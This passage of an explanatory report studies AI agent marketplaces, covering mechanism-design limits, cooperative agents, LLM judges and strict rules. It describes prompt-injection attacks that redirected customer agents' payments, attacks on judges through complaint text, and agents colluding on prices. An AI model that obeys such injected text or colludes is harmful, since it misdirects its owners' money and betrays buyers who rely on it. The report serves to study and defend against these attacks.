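Δ(*M*) = average of (best possible total payoff − best total payoff that selfish agents reach under *M*)

Their theorem shows that this loss is above zero for every available mechanism, under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many agents, actions and situations, and each situation has some chance of arising.
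- The mechanism must apply the same rules in any two situations that its language cannot tell apart.
- Each agent cares only about its own payoff, and the agents settle on choices from which none of them gains by departing alone.
- Whatever mechanism the designer picks, there is some chance of a situation in which the best outcome for the group is unstable, because at least one agent would gain by departing from it.

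The average loss is at least the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest loss from any outcome worse than the best one. For example, if unverifiable claims about testing cost the firms $1,000 in one order out of ten, they lose at least $100 per order on average.

The theorem depends mostly on the last assumption, which already supposes that selfish agents sometimes miss the best outcome. The rest mainly adds up what they lose. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often real markets fit the assumption. Huang and colleagues accept that it fails if contracts can cover everything that matters, or can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. For instance, a warranty could make the seller test its sensors if somebody could tell a faulty sensor from one that the buyer had installed badly. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued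 in 1999 that parties can sometimes avoid the problem by basing a contract on payoffs instead of events, provided they can predict the payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Other economists doubt that real parties can do this. The wording of the claim has also become more modest. The May version refers to a loss that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate, while the abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* on the website of the conference ICML has "no common mechanism".

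### What cooperative agents add

Agents that care about one another's results can close the gap. Huang and colleagues suppose that agent *i* maximises

Vᵢ = uᵢ + λW

where uᵢ is its own payoff, W is everyone's total payoff, and λ measures how much it cares about the total. Testing the sensors lowers the seller's payoff by $500 and raises the total by $1,000, so the seller tests if λ is above 0.5. No inspector has to watch.

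They tried this with five language models in the prisoner's dilemma and in the stag hunt, a game where cooperating is best only if the other player also cooperates. They added a hidden choice between high and low effort, which contracts could not cover. The table gives average scores for reaching the best joint result, where 100 is perfect.

| Game | Instructions to the agents | No contract | Written contract, not enforced | Contract enforced by code |
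|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Maximise your own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Neither instruction | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt | Maximise your own payoff | 15.1 | 16.7 | 32.1 |
| Stag hunt | Neither instruction | 28.1 | 94.4 | 82.4 |
| Stag hunt | Maximise the group's payoff | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.7 |

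Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated 82 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 98 per cent in the stag hunt, but they often chose low effort, which the contract could not punish. When Huang and colleagues removed this hidden choice of effort, the gap between selfish and cooperative agents shrank to 16 points in each game, a difference that could be due to chance. Enforcement therefore worked fairly well on the actions the contract could punish.

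The cooperative agents scored almost perfectly, as expected, because their instructions told them to choose the best joint result. Agents given neither cooperative nor selfish instructions did at least as well with a written contract that nobody enforced as with an enforced one. This supports using agent-asserted rules, but only if the other owner has not told its agent to be selfish. A buyer cannot check that, because it cannot read the seller's instructions.

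A buyer also cannot count on a model to cooperate by default. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how each model played without a contract or special instructions. The estimate was 4.1 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for GPT-5.4, and zero for the other three. Four of the five would therefore skip the sensor test. They also acknowledge that a single selfish agent can exploit a cooperative group. They suggest that agents might inspect one another's code before working together, which would require firms to reveal code they usually keep private.

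### Persuasion that breaks no rule

A language-model buyer can also lose money because of messages that would pass any format check. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and make payments. The businesses were restaurants and building contractors, and the larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

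To test manipulation, the researchers changed businesses' descriptions of themselves. Some descriptions listed false awards, such as a place in the Michelin Guide. Others cited thousands of made-up satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. The most direct attacks, known as prompt injection, contained text disguised as a system instruction that ordered customers' agents to choose the business. The stronger version also included made-up emergencies, such as an FBI investigation of the competitors.

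The results varied widely by model. The last column comes from a separate test of how often customers' agents accepted the first offer they received instead of the second or third.

| Customer's model | Effect of the manipulated descriptions | Accepted the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually none | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little, except from the stronger prompt injection | 86.7% |
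| GPT-4o | Prompt injection redirected all payments | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompt injection redirected all payments; false awards and popularity claims also worked | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | Prompt injection redirected all payments; false awards and popularity claims also worked | 100% |

For Gemini, average payments to honest restaurants appear to have fallen to 1.6 out of a possible 3 under the stronger injection. Bansal and colleagues count GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but a chart caption in Microsoft's own summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to how often the same tricks would work on current models.

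A market could make some of these lies checkable, for example by displaying a Michelin award only if Michelin had signed it. But "Don't risk food poisoning!" contains no claim that a program could check against a record, and a ban on the phrase would also block a restaurant describing its own hygiene.

Because agents prefer first offers, a business may not need to lie to gain an advantage. Bansal and colleagues found that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a seller could profit more from a faster computer than from better goods. Some agents also did worse when they had many options. When the limit on search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers using Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 1,800 to 600, according to Microsoft. A dishonest owner could exploit this by registering dozens of irrelevant businesses, each with an accurate description.

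### Language models as judges

The usual remedy is to have another language model check whether the messages break the rules. A model can apply "do not mislead the buyer" to a sentence nobody anticipated, which no CoordX rule can do. For example, it might flag that customers who reorder within a month could be replacing faulty goods.

But such judges make many mistakes. In Ye and Steinhardt's 2026 study of false reports, a more expensive model disagreed with the judge on 28 per cent of the chatbot agents it had cleared, and they had no certain way to tell which was right. A vague rule makes this worse, because even two careful people might disagree about whether an advertisement misleads.

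Even a fairly accurate judge can harm more honest agents than dishonest ones if dishonest messages are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 messages mislead the buyer, and the judge catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 18 misleading messages and 49 honest ones. A market that fined the sender of every flagged message would punish nearly three honest agents for each dishonest one. The judge would still be useful for narrowing the 1,000 messages to 67 for a person to read.

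An agent can also attack the judge through the text of a complaint, which might contain a hidden instruction to rule in the buyer's favour, much like the instructions in the restaurant descriptions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite tests by Nasr and colleagues of 12 recent defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the designers of most had reported almost no successful attacks in their original tests. A judge that performs well against ordinary sellers may therefore fail against a seller that has studied it.

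Designers can limit the damage by limiting the judge's powers. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues also describe, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted text, seeing private data, and changing something in the outside world. A judge that reads both firms' complaints, sees their confidential contracts and releases the $10,000 has all three. A person could approve each payment, or the judge could work without the confidential contracts.

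Language models can also help earlier, by turning an agreement into code. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the agents negotiated in English and a separate model wrote the enforced contract in Python. Nobody measured how faithfully the code matched the agreement. Huang and colleagues drew on an older idea, the "Ricardian contract", which addresses possible mismatches by making the English text binding. Code carries out as much of the text as possible, and a court settles disputes based on it. The firms then get automatic payment for routine sales and human judgement for the rest, but they need a court with authority over both.

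### What strict rules cost

Designers can rely less on judges by restricting what agents may say or do. Glukhov and colleagues consider a system that permits only approved templates. A sensor market might accept only "I offer [quantity] of [item] for [price]". This would keep out false awards and warnings about food poisoning, as long as the blanks accept only quantities, items and prices. But it would also stop a buyer from asking whether the sensors work in salt water. Bansal and colleagues see such conversations as a main benefit of agent markets, because agents can find out with little effort about options that a seller's website doesn't list.

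Restrictions on actions also prevent some useful work. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, bases an agent's plan only on its owner's request, so that text from strangers cannot change what the agent does. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that it completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent without any defence. For an agent that handles payments, provable security may justify losing seven percentage points.

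Strict rules do more harm when agents write them badly. Huang and colleagues also had groups of agents share a fishing lake. When the fish bred at a known, fixed rate, selfish agents could have written the ideal catch limit into a contract, but they set limits far below it. The lake lasted an average of 8.3 months with an enforced contract, compared with 6.2 without one, but the agents' efficiency score fell from 0.84 to 0.65. The agents renegotiated clearly wasteful contracts in only 12 per cent of rounds.

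Joint checking also reduces privacy. If the buyer, the seller and the carrier each check every entry, each holds a copy of the whole record. The carrier might learn what the sensors cost, and a second buyer on the same record might learn what the first one paid. Sellers could also use the record to match one another's prices, as Anthropic's agents did through a public listings board.

Encrypting entries protects privacy but prevents some checks. If the seller hides the price from the carrier, the carrier's computer can't check a CoordX rule that the price must stay below $10,000, and marks it "unverified". The carrier then has to refuse a sale that may be valid or approve one that it has not checked. Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this problem, because they can show that a hidden price is below $10,000 without revealing it. But they need a precise condition such as "below $10,000", so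 they can't similarly prove that a hidden message is not misleading.
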